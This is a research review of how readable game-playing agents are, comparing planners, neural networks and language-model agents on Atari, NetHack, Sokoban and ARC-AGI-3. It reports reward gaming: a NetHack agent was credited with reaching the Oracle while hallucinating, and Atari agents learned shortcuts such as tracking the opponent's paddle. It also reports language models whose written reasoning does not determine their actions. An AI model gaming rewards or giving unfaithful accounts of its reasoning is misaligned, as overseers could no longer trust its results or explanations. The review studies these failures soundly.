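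In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints gives the player a point, and the tenth kills the player and deducts 20 points. A planner that simulates its next step can predict that the tenth mint is fatal, while a network has to learn that the same object becomes fatal after nine. The networks did worse than all six planners, although their training had not converged by the end. Planners can also fail here if they learn general rules during play and then stop checking them against the simulator.

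In Invest, the player can give points to three bankers and get more back later. The green banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 turns, the red one takes 7 and returns 15 after 60, and the blue one takes 5 and returns 10 after 90. The five networks used only the green banker, although the red one earns about twice as much per turn. After each investment they ran to a far corner of the map and waited there until the points arrived. Some chose the top corner and others the bottom.

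Bontrager and colleagues watched the recordings and noticed that the walk took about as long as the repayment. They infer that the networks had linked the reward to touching the corner tile, much as pigeons in an experiment by the psychologist B. F. Skinner repeated whatever they had been doing when food arrived. The habit lowers the score by delaying the next investment, but the networks still outscored five of the six planners. Anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that the networks understood investment better than most of the planners did.

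### Atari: seconds of search against a fraction of a millisecond

Early comparisons on Atari heavily favoured planners. IW(1), the simplest form of iterated width, outscored the deep Q-network in all seven games DeepMind first tested the network on. The table below also gives the scores of two agents from *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014). One is a tree search that uses the emulator, and the other is a network trained to copy that search.

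| Game | Deep Q-network | Copy of the planner | Tree search | IW(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4092 | 5388 | 7233 | 9108 |
| Breakout | 168 | 215 | 406 | 384 |
| Enduro | 470 | 601 | 788 | 500 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1952 | 13,189 | 18,850 | 3705 |
| Seaquest | 1705 | 2701 | 3257 | 14,272 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 670 | 2354 | 2877 |

The figures for IW(1) come from a separate experiment, and the other three agents made 5 percent of their moves at random. Lipovetzky and colleagues also warn that planners and trained controllers are not directly comparable because the two compute different things. The researchers consider learning a controller the harder task.

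The planners needed far more time per move than the trained controllers. IW(1) took about 25 seconds per move in Seaquest, where a move is chosen every five frames, or twelve times per second of play. At that rate, a five-minute episode takes 25 hours. Guo and colleagues measured about 0.0001 seconds per move for a deep Q-network on their computer.

The version of iterated width in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time* (2018) works from screen images and plans over very short time windows to approach real-time play. How much a shorter window lowered scores depended on the search algorithm. *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* reports that cutting the planning window from 32 seconds to half a second lowered the original algorithm's score in Asterix from 262,500 to 1,350, while the score of a variant that explores one complete line of play at a time fell only from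 66,100 to 45,780.

### Training a network to copy a planner

Guo and colleagues wanted a player as strong as the planner and as fast as the network. They had tree search play each game 800 times from start to finish, which took a few days per game on a multicore computer. In most games it ran 10,000 simulations before every move. They recorded each move the planner chose and the four frames before it, then trained a network with the same design as the deep Q-network to predict the move from the frames.

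A network trained this way can reach positions that the planner never did, where it has no examples to follow. In an improved version, the planner played only the first 200 games. The partly trained network played the rest in batches, while the planner supplied the move it would have made in each position. This version, shown in the table above, beat the deep Q-network in every game except Pong, where both were nearly perfect.

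The network trained to copy the planner has the same design as the deep Q-network and does not look ahead during play, so its higher scores come from better training. It closed about two thirds of the gap between the deep Q-network and the planner in Q*bert, but only 5 percent in Space Invaders. In some games, therefore, much of the planner's advantage did not depend on planning during play.

The network also inherited a fault from the planner. In Seaquest, it often failed to pick up divers close to the submarine. The game awards points for divers only when the player brings six of them to the surface, which takes longer than the 300 steps that the planner simulated. The planner's simulations never included that reward, so neither the planner nor the network collected divers on purpose. Guo and colleagues could explain the fault because they knew the planner's 300-step limit, a setting that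 does not appear in the network's weights.

MuZero also uses search to train a network, but it searches with a model it has learned. Researchers usually compare its results in human-normalised scores, which put random play at 0 percent and a human tester at 100:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero reached a median human-normalized score of 2041 percent and a mean of 4999 percent across 57 Atari games. R2D2, the best earlier agent, learned without a model and reached 1921 and 4025 percent. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the games, with 20 billion frames of training per game (more than ten years of continuous play) against 37.5 billion for R2D2. In a separate comparison limited to 200 million frames per game, a version of MuZero that reran its search on old games reached a median of 731 percent, against 431 percent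 for the best agent without a model.

These comparisons are between whole systems, so they cannot isolate the effect of planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues came closer in a Ms. Pac-Man test that replaced MuZero's training rule with Q-learning and removed the search. This agent matched R2D2 but learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score. Together with the earlier finding that the trained MuZero plays Atari well with almost no search, this suggests that planning helped mainly during training.

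*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares two kinds of planning. Decision-time planning computes a move for the current state and then usually discards the work. Background planning uses simulated experience to improve stored value estimates, which the agent later looks up quickly. In the paper's small experiments, older forms of decision-time planning did worse than background planning, while modern forms, which also learn from real play, did as well or better. Only decision-time planning produces a plan for each move that a reader could inspect.

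### Memorised games and sticky actions

The Atari emulator is deterministic, so a game always starts in the same state and the same sequence of buttons always has the same result. A planner that can save and restore the state therefore sees exactly what will happen after each move. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a cruder algorithm that also relies on determinism. Called the Brute, it stores every sequence of actions it has tried, replays the best one and occasionally inserts a random move to look for something better. In an earlier test, it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

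To expose such agents, Machado and colleagues added "sticky actions" to the emulator. At every frame, the emulator has a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A new action starts a third of a frame late on average. This delay is too short to hinder an agent that responds to the screen, but it is enough to disrupt a memorised sequence.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Deep Q-network, deterministic | Deep Q-network, sticky |
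|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6909 | 308 | 3501 | 3123 |
| Beam Rider | 1132 | 428 | 4687 | 4552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1397 | 1431 |
| Space Invaders | 1432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute outscored the deep Q-network in Asterix and Space Invaders without using the screen as input. Its record is completely readable, a list of button presses and the score they produced, but it contains no reason for any press except the final score.

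Machado and colleagues considered milder remedies, such as starting each game after a random number of idle frames. This has no effect in Freeway, and methods like the Brute still perform well with it.

The test included no planner that looks ahead. Sticky actions would make an emulator-based plan less exact, because each simulated sequence of moves becomes one possible outcome among many. The sequences that IW(1) explored could run to 60 moves or more. If each of 60 moves changes the button, the chance that none of them starts late is 0.75<sup>60</sup>, or about 3 in 100 million. Most one-frame delays do no harm, but a person reading such a plan cannot treat its later states as predictions of what will appear on the screen.

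Machado and colleagues also caution that a high score does not always mean good play, since in some games an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore the main goal.

Researchers now use Atari scores mostly to compare training methods, because agents passed the human testers on most games years ago. Clark and colleagues' desktop agent is a recent example.

### NetHack: hand-written rules against networks

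In the comparisons so far, the planners had a forward model and the networks did not. The NetHack Challenge at the 2021 NeurIPS conference removed that difference and ranked both kinds of program together. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987 in which the player must descend about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and bring it back to the entrance. Each game generates a new dungeon and ends permanently when the player dies. A winning game can last more than 100,000 steps.

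*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 631 submissions over 144 days. The organisers ranked entries first by number of wins, then by median score, and ran each finalist for 4096 games. No program came close to winning. Programs without a neural network took the top three places, and the best of them had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry with a network, by team RAPH. RAPH's program was a hybrid that used hand-written rules to decide when to eat, explore or fight, and its network only in fights.

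The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5300 points, just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score. Human players who win the game average 6.98 million. Some of AutoAscend's rules are easy to state. It eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full, falls back on stored rations when hungry, and prays when it is fainting from hunger, but no more than once every 500 turns. In a fight, a hand-written formula gives each of 34 possible actions a priority, and the program takes the action with the highest priority.

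This result supports readable agents but not planning, because AutoAscend as a whole does not search through possible futures. It is a large behaviour tree that chooses a strategy according to the current state, such as exploring, fighting or emergency healing, and interrupts it when another becomes more urgent. Some strategies run over many moves, including one that solves the Sokoban puzzles found in the dungeon. Hambro and colleagues say that programmers could build knowledge of the game directly into the hand-written programs, while the networks had no good way to take in facts such as the strength of a monster.

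The longer such a program is, the harder it is to read. Hambro and colleagues note that these entries were often many thousands of lines long, and AutoAscend's programmers built a special tool to display and debug what it was doing. A person can check any one rule, but predicting the next move may require checking dozens.

Because the ranking gave more weight to the median score than to the best games, many entries concentrated on weak characters. Some kept these characters on the upper levels, away from dangerous monsters, but food runs out there and many of them starved.

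Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, tried to close the gap between neural agents and hand-written programs by training networks to imitate AutoAscend, the winning program, much as Guo and colleagues had learned from tree search. They extended AutoAscend's code to record which strategy it was using at each moment, generated a large set of example games and trained networks on them. Combining this imitation with learning from play raised the median score 25 percent above that of earlier purely neural agents. The best hand-written programs still scored much higher, even when the networks were made larger.

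Another NetHack agent earned a reward without doing its task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, describes Motif, a method that Klissarov and colleagues published in 2024. Motif trained a network on a language model's judgements of which game events looked like progress. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle. The program that checked the task recorded a success because an Oracle symbol stood next to the player, but the player was hallucinating, a condition in which NetHack draws creatures as other creatures.

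### Language-model agents in 2026

The current NetHack results come from language models and use a different scale. The BALROG benchmark scores an agent by the deepest level and highest experience level it reaches, based on how often human players who got that far went on to win. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best published score for a single game as 20.6 percent, by GPT-6 Astra. The paper's own agent reached 25.7 percent in one game. That comparison does not score AutoAscend and these agents on the same scale, so it does not show which plays better.

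PRO-LONG gives a language model a complete log of the game, which the model searches by writing and running code. After every action, the software records the action, the model's short statement of its plan and the resulting screen. Fox, Wang and colleagues had the model play series of five games, keeping the log from one game to the next. With GPT-5.6, the best score in each series averaged 24.5 percent with the log and 13.5 percent without it, and the best series reached 40.8 percent. All five games in a series use the same random seed, so part of the gain may come from knowing a particular dungeon, a milder form of what the Brute exploited.

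ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark, consists of small puzzle games with undisclosed rules. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colours and has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The game waits for each move. If a strong human player needs *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

min((*h*/*a*)², 1.15).

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more.

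The top scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent during 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, GPT-5.6 Sol then set a record of 7.8 percent, and Opus 5 raised it to 30.2 percent. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. Smaller models remained far behind, with Inkling 2 Small at 2.55 percent.

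As with GVGAI and Atari, what an agent receives strongly affects its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent, at a lower cost, with software that also preserves its opaque reasoning between requests. This second setup hid more of the model's working memory from people.

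Developers and ARC Prize have argued over which test setups are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, who rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

Some of these agents plan in the classical sense. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. Without being told to, PRO-LONG's model wrote a simulator of the game in code and extended it when later levels introduced switches. It then searched breadth-first through the joint positions of the blocks and found routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100 percent in all five attempts, while the same model without the log averaged 34.2 percent. Schema, a system built around this idea, has the model write a function that predicts the next grid. Schema then checks the function against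 recorded moves and uses it to search for a plan. It scored 99 percent on the public games when its developers kept the better of up to two attempts at each.

Vellido and colleagues' planners needed rules that someone had written in advance. Here the agent writes the rules itself, as code that a person can read, run and compare with the game. The model that writes the code is a large neural network, as opaque as any other, so the code shows the plan but not how the model arrived at the rules.

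ARC Prize reads such records separately from scoring. For its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, its staff reviewed 160 replays alongside the models' written reasoning to see how each attempt went, and described the scores as "just one data point".

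## Tests of explanations against what agents do

An explanation of a move names a cause, and in a video game an experimenter can often change that cause and see whether the agent acts differently. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The same method can test whether an agent is as competent as it seems, because an agent that has learned what a game is about should still play well when the game becomes slightly easier.

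### Saliency maps

The most common explanation of a network's move on Atari is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen that is bright wherever the picture strongly affects the network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made such maps for actor-critic networks by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time:

Φ(*I<sub>t</sub>*, *i*, *j*) = *I<sub>t</sub>* ⊙ (1 − *M*(*i*, *j*)) + *A*(*I<sub>t</sub>*) ⊙ *M*(*i*, *j*)

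Here *I<sub>t</sub>* is the frame at time *t*, *A*(*I<sub>t</sub>*) is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask *M*(*i*, *j*) is close to 1 at the point (*i*, *j*) and falls towards 0 away from it, so only the patch around that point loses detail. Blurring a patch that contains the ball in Pong gives the network less information about where the ball is.

The network then processes both versions of the frame. Its policy output is a list of numbers π<sub>*u*</sub>, one per action, which a last step turns into probabilities. The saliency of the patch is half the squared distance between the two lists:

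*S*(*t*, *i*, *j*) = ½ ‖π<sub>*u*</sub>(*I*<sub>1:*t*</sub>) − π<sub>*u*</sub>(*I′*<sub>1:*t*</sub>)‖²

*I*<sub>1:*t*</sub> stands for all the frames so far, and *I′*<sub>1:*t*</sub> for the same frames with the last one blurred. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction, giving 256 patches on their 80-by-80 frames, and drew a second map for the critic's value estimate.

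The saliency map shows how much a region matters, but not in which direction or why. Suppose the network's numbers for left, right and stay are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Blurring one patch changes them to 1.4, 1.8 and 0.5, so the agent would now go right. Blurring another changes them to 2.6, 0.2 and 0.5, so the agent would still go left, and left's lead over right would grow. The formula gives both patches a saliency of ½ × (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.5, so they look equally bright.

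People therefore have to infer the reason themselves. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Before that shot, the map was bright on the agent's paddle and dark on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works against this one predictable opponent. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the critic's map lit up at the left end of the wall for about 70 frames. They interpreted this as a plan to dig a tunnel so that the ball could bounce around behind the wall and score quickly.

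Greydanus and colleagues also tested saliency maps on networks they had trained to copy a strong agent's moves, with a row of "hint" pixels drawn at the top of each frame. For some networks the hints encoded the strong agent's next move, and for others they were random. All the networks played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. However, only the first group's saliency maps were bright on the hints. So a saliency map can reveal a cue that an agent should not be using, at least when the cue is in a part of the screen where nothing else happens.

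### Moving the bricks

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues suggest stating each claim in a falsifiable form: certain objects are salient, which means that the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. The experimenter then changes the game in a way that should leave the representation applicable. Blurring is a poor way to do this because it produces screens that the game never would. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can place every object anywhere, to test three claims about actor-critic networks with three kinds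 of saliency map.

Atrey and colleagues first tested the claim about tunnels in Breakout. If the agent aims at tunnels, the bright region should move with the tunnel. They shifted the brick wall sideways with its tunnel intact, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern, nor did mirroring the whole scene. The brightness depended on the tunnel's position on the screen, so it was weak evidence that the network had any general notion of a tunnel.

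The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the saliency map often marked the displayed score as brightly as the player's own figure. One possible interpretation is that the agent uses the score to tell where it is in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score, by freezing it, counting it down from 3000, resetting it to zero at intervals or replacing it with random values, and played 50 games under each condition. Each change altered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the network, which is useful to know because the agent should ignore it, but the map looked much the same whether altering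 the score did great harm or little.

The third claim was that an enemy in Amidar becomes more salient as it approaches, because the agent has learned to avoid nearby enemies. In 1000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation between distance and saliency (−0.28). When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy closer and further away, the correlation was −0.03, and none of the other enemies showed a clear effect either.

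They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable as explanations. Their evidence comes from two games and one training method, so it does not show that every reading of a map is wrong. But three plausible readings failed when the objects were moved, so the burden of proof now falls on whoever offers such a reading.

### Better maps and the missing answer key

Later work improved the maps. Saulières describes SARFA, a method that uses two criteria, specificity and relevance. A region counts for a move only if disturbing it changes the value of that move in particular (specificity), and changes that affect only other moves count for little (relevance). This partly fixes the weakness in the example above, where any change in any number made a patch brighter. Saulières also describes sanity checks in which researchers disrupt what the network has learned and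 draw the maps again. The maps should look different, because a map that stays the same cannot be showing what the network learned.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the maps to measure training instead of explaining single moves. It reports an earlier study in which, as training went on, agents' maps became more similar to where human players look and their scores improved. This is informative about learning, but a network could respond to the same places as a person for a different reason.

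These checks can test whether a map is stable or plausible, but they cannot compare it with the true reason for a trained network's move, because nobody knows that reason. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, propose testing explanation methods on game programs, where the correct answer can be looked up. They rewrote the whole Atari console as differentiable software, because many explanation methods calculate how a small change in an input would change an output. Their version reproduces the memory and screen of the reference emulator exactly in 64 games. If a method attributed a pixel to a byte of the game's program, researchers could check whether it was right. This adapts to current methods the experiment that Jonas and Kording ran on a simulated chip. So far Maier and colleagues have shown only that the calculation works for the path from the joystick to the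 screen. A method that passed would have explained a program written by people, which may be easier to explain than a trained network.

### Easier games, lower scores

Researchers can also test an agent's competence without using explanations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents, with no further training, on altered versions of the Atari games they had mastered. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites selected bytes of the console's memory while the game runs. The first release, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations of 16 games, and a later release has more than 224 variations of 33.

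Most of the changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Earlier tests had made games harder, and a lower score on a harder game proves little. To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version followed by the altered one, for 15 minutes each. The analysis covers 128 people.

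The agents were a deep Q-network, three later variants of it, and two actor-critic agents, PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA used a larger network than most of the others. All six had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The table gives typical scores on the original game, then on the altered one.

| Game and change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
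| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 5431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1373 → 7540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6244 → 0 | 460 → 2431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4173 → 475 | 1406 → 1158 | 11,514 → 8252 | 238 → 287 |

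People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. Every algorithm lost a significant share of its score across the full set of about 30 variations. IMPALA held up best and still averaged above the expert human level on the altered games, but it also lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people played.

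The effects depended on the particular change and agent, and the original scores gave no indication of them. Colouring all the bricks in Breakout red did PPO no harm (391 before, 413 after), but colouring the paddle and ball red ruined its play. In the Freeway variant that leaves the stopped cars at the edge of the screen, PPO improved to 39, while IMPALA, which had coped perfectly with the other variant, fell to 11. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still, the deep Q-network's score quadrupled.

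### One game step by step

Pong shows how a high score can hide a shortcut.

1. The game's program moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The height of the paddle therefore nearly always matches the height of the ball.
2. Training rewards the network for returning the ball. The ball's position tells it where to stand, and so does the opponent's paddle. Nothing in the reward favours one cue over the other.
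3. Blüml and colleagues located the byte that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value means that the ball is travelling towards the agent, their program writes the opponent's previous height back into memory, so the opponent freezes after each return.
4. The agent plays this version without any new training. The ball is as visible as before and the opponent is no stronger, so a player who watches the ball loses nothing.
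5. The deep Q-network goes from winning by 19 points on average to losing by 15.

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculate a performance change, where *M* is the player's score and *R* the score of random play:

[(*M*<sub>altered</sub> − *R*<sub>altered</sub>) − (*M*<sub>original</sub> − *R*<sub>original</sub>)] / |*M*<sub>original</sub> − *R*<sub>original</sub>|

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. From the original to the altered version, the deep Q-network's score falls from 39.6 points above random to 5.6 (−86 percent), while people's rises from 5.4 points above random to 8.4 (+55 percent). The percentages make the contrast look larger than it is in points, because the people were beginners who lost badly in both versions. They scored −12 in the altered version, far below IMPALA's 6. They also all played the altered version last, so part of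 their gain may be practice. The study shows that people who learned a game in half an hour kept what they had learned when it was altered, and that agents with 200 million frames of experience often did not.

A drop in score doesn't identify its cause. The networks receive greyscale images, so colouring a paddle red gives it an unfamiliar brightness, and a network that had been tracking the right object could still fail to recognise it. In Kangaroo, the agents had been collecting points by punching monkeys instead of climbing to the baby kangaroo, so removing the monkeys removed their source of points. The fault there was the agents' goal, not a misread cue. Pong is a stronger case for a shortcut because several interventions agree. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made the opponent invisible while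 it went on playing, and the network could no longer catch the ball. Importance maps of the same kind of network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from sensible play.

The network scores 19 against the usual opponent but −15 once the opponent changes its habits. Because the network is opaque, researchers had to guess which cue to alter to discover this, and a network that passes one such test may still depend on a cue that nobody thought of. *JAXtari* makes such tests easier, because its rewritten games let researchers move ladders or turn a bonus into a penalty by editing a few lines of code. Delfosse and colleagues again found that PPO agents usually scored lower on altered games. Their agents also learned the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist as agents trained on the original console games, so these shortcuts do not depend on a quirk of one emulator.

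### Readable policies and planners under the same test

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found the Pong shortcut because they had built an agent whose decision rules they could read. Their program lists the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the program then converts the network into a decision tree. This agent, too, had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, but the researchers could see the dependence. They removed it by deleting the distance between the two paddles from the agent's inputs and training again.

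When Blüml and colleagues ran readable agents of this type on the altered games, the agents' performance fell by about 20 percent overall, the smallest drop of any agent tested, and by less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games. This robustness comes partly from the input, since a change of colour barely affects an agent that receives a list of objects. All the agents that worked from objects still performed much worse under most changes to the rules of play.

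An agent that plans with a correct forward model should avoid this kind of failure. In the altered Pong, if its simulator included the alteration, it would simulate the frozen opponent, see where the ball goes and move there. The Sokoban agents described at the beginning differ in the same way. If someone moves a wall, the stored table of moves is out of date, but a planner that reads the new level plans again. This is inferred from how the agents are designed, because Blüml and colleagues tested no agent that searches during play.

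The exemption doesn't apply when the planner relies on something it has learned. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), agents plan with learned forward models to push a T-shaped block into place. For most of the models, success dropped sharply after mild changes to colours, sizes or shapes, and a model's prediction error did not reliably indicate whether planning with it would succeed. Planners with a learned component can fail even when their forward model is perfect. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, searches with the exact rules of the game but uses a neural network to judge positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo that wins by surrounding a ring-shaped group of its stones. The attack works even when KataGo examines 10 million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to use it without a computer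 and beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker still won 56 percent of games against the updated program at 65,536 visits per move, although more search generally lowered attackers' success. KataGo's search tree during such a game would contain only legal moves and correct positions. The error is in the network's judgement of the ring, and the tree records that judgement as a number with no explanation.

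### Written reasoning

A language model that plays a game usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, which looks like the readable record that a deep Q-network lacks. This text is faithful if it reflects what determined the action. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual tests: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rewording it, or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is missing or wrong, the reasoning did not determine it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the text's influence on the answer varies substantially between tasks, so a model that reasons faithfully about arithmetic may not do so about a game.

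In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and examined two steps separately, from the reasoning to the stated decision and from the stated decision to the action. The models almost always acted on their stated decisions. When they had to write the decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program instead guessed the decision from phrases in the free text, the rates for Claude and Gemini appeared to be 26 and 22 percent, because the program often picked the wrong action from sentences that mention two, such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger". *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) raises the same problem for the classifiers that grade written reasoning.

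In Wang's poker tests, language models' decisions did not always follow from their stated reasoning. Wang asked the models to write down their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in, their rule for deciding and their decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the price at 0.167. Its rule was to raise if the chance exceeded the price by more than 0.05, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". In 218 of the 653 mistakes that Wang could analyse, the decision did not follow from the model's own figures and rule. All but one of these decisions were more cautious than the rule required. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such mistakes from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. Only 8 percent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's mistakes were of this type.

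In these hands, something other than the written calculation determined the model's action, perhaps a general tendency to hedge. A reader who checked only that the action matched the stated decision would have missed this. If the calculation had agreed with the action, that would not have proved much either, since a model can decide first and then write figures that fit.

Researchers can use chess to test whether an explanation gives the reason for a move or only names it. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had GPT-4.1-mini solve endgame puzzles and explain its moves. She then deleted every direct mention of the move from the explanation and asked a second model to identify which move it supported. The table shows how often two such models answered correctly on 50 puzzles.

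| What the second model receives | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| The position and the explanation, with moves deleted | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| The position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| The position and the full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Without the name of the move, the explanation was barely more useful than the position alone. These two models read chess positions poorly and often failed to name any move, which lowers every figure in the first three rows. GPT-4.1-mini did much better, recovering 38 to 40 percent of moves from its own edited explanations, but it may have found the same move again from the position rather than the explanation.

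Text can still change a model's choice. Parfenova had another model rank all legal moves, with and without an explanation from a different puzzle. The correct move was in the top three in 42 percent of puzzles without an explanation and 26 percent with a short, irrelevant one. Text advice had a similar effect in Li and Shi's Atari experiment. So written reasoning can influence a move without being the reason for it. The models in the poker and chess experiments were well behind the best models of 2026, so their error rates may not apply to stronger players.

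Monte Carlo tree search plays the action with the highest average value at the root, so swapping that average with another action's in the search record would change the move. No experiment is needed to show that the averages mattered, because the program chooses its move from them alone. By contrast, the text a language model writes is one of many inputs to the network that produces its next word, and only an experiment can show how much that text affected the move.

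Language models can gain this property of search by writing a program and using its output as their decision. *Lie to Me* describes a method that translates a question into code or logical rules and runs them, so the answer follows from the written steps by construction. The agents that wrote their own simulators for ARC-AGI-3 did this for games, but the method works only where a game's rules can be written as code.

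## Measurements of plans inside agents

While an agent plays, researchers can record the internal activity that turns the screen image into an action. They can test how much of the agent's future behaviour this activity predicts, and overwrite parts of it to see whether the agent then acts differently. Most of this work uses a version of Sokoban in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets and the boxes stay on the board.

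### Predicting the next five moves

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested how well someone with full access to an agent's calculations could predict its behaviour. They trained four kinds of agent on 25 million steps of Sokoban each and, for every agent, chose the internal information most likely to be useful.

| Agent | How it chooses a move | Internal information |
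|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search in a learned model | The line of play that the search visited most |
| Thinker | A network that has learned how to try out moves in a learned model | Every line of play it tried |
| DRC | A network with memory and no forward model | The contents of its memory |
| IMPALA | An actor-critic network with no forward model | The activity of its last convolutional layer |

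*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM). The DRC runs its three layers three times before each move, carrying its memory from one run to the next. It solves more levels with extra time to compute before its first move, so Chung and colleagues call it an implicit planner. They class IMPALA as a non-planning agent because agents like it usually do poorly in games that need planning.

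Chung and colleagues then trained a separate neural network, the predictor, on up to 50,000 recorded actions of each agent. A prediction counted as correct only if it got all of the agent's next five actions right. Given only the board and the agent's current action, the predictor was right about MuZero 40 percent of the time. When it also received MuZero's most-visited line of play, it was right 87 percent of the time. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83 to 97 percent. Thinker's plans improved predictions by a similar amount, while the hidden activity of the DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

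Chung and colleagues consider this an advantage of explicit planning because of the form of the information. MuZero's plan is already a list of actions, which the agent mostly follows, although it searches again before each move and can change the plan. Hidden activity has to be decoded first, and a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the activity contains a plan, because it may only describe the board in a way that is easier to learn from. IMPALA's activity helped about as much as the DRC's, which suggests that at least some of the gain came from this kind of description.

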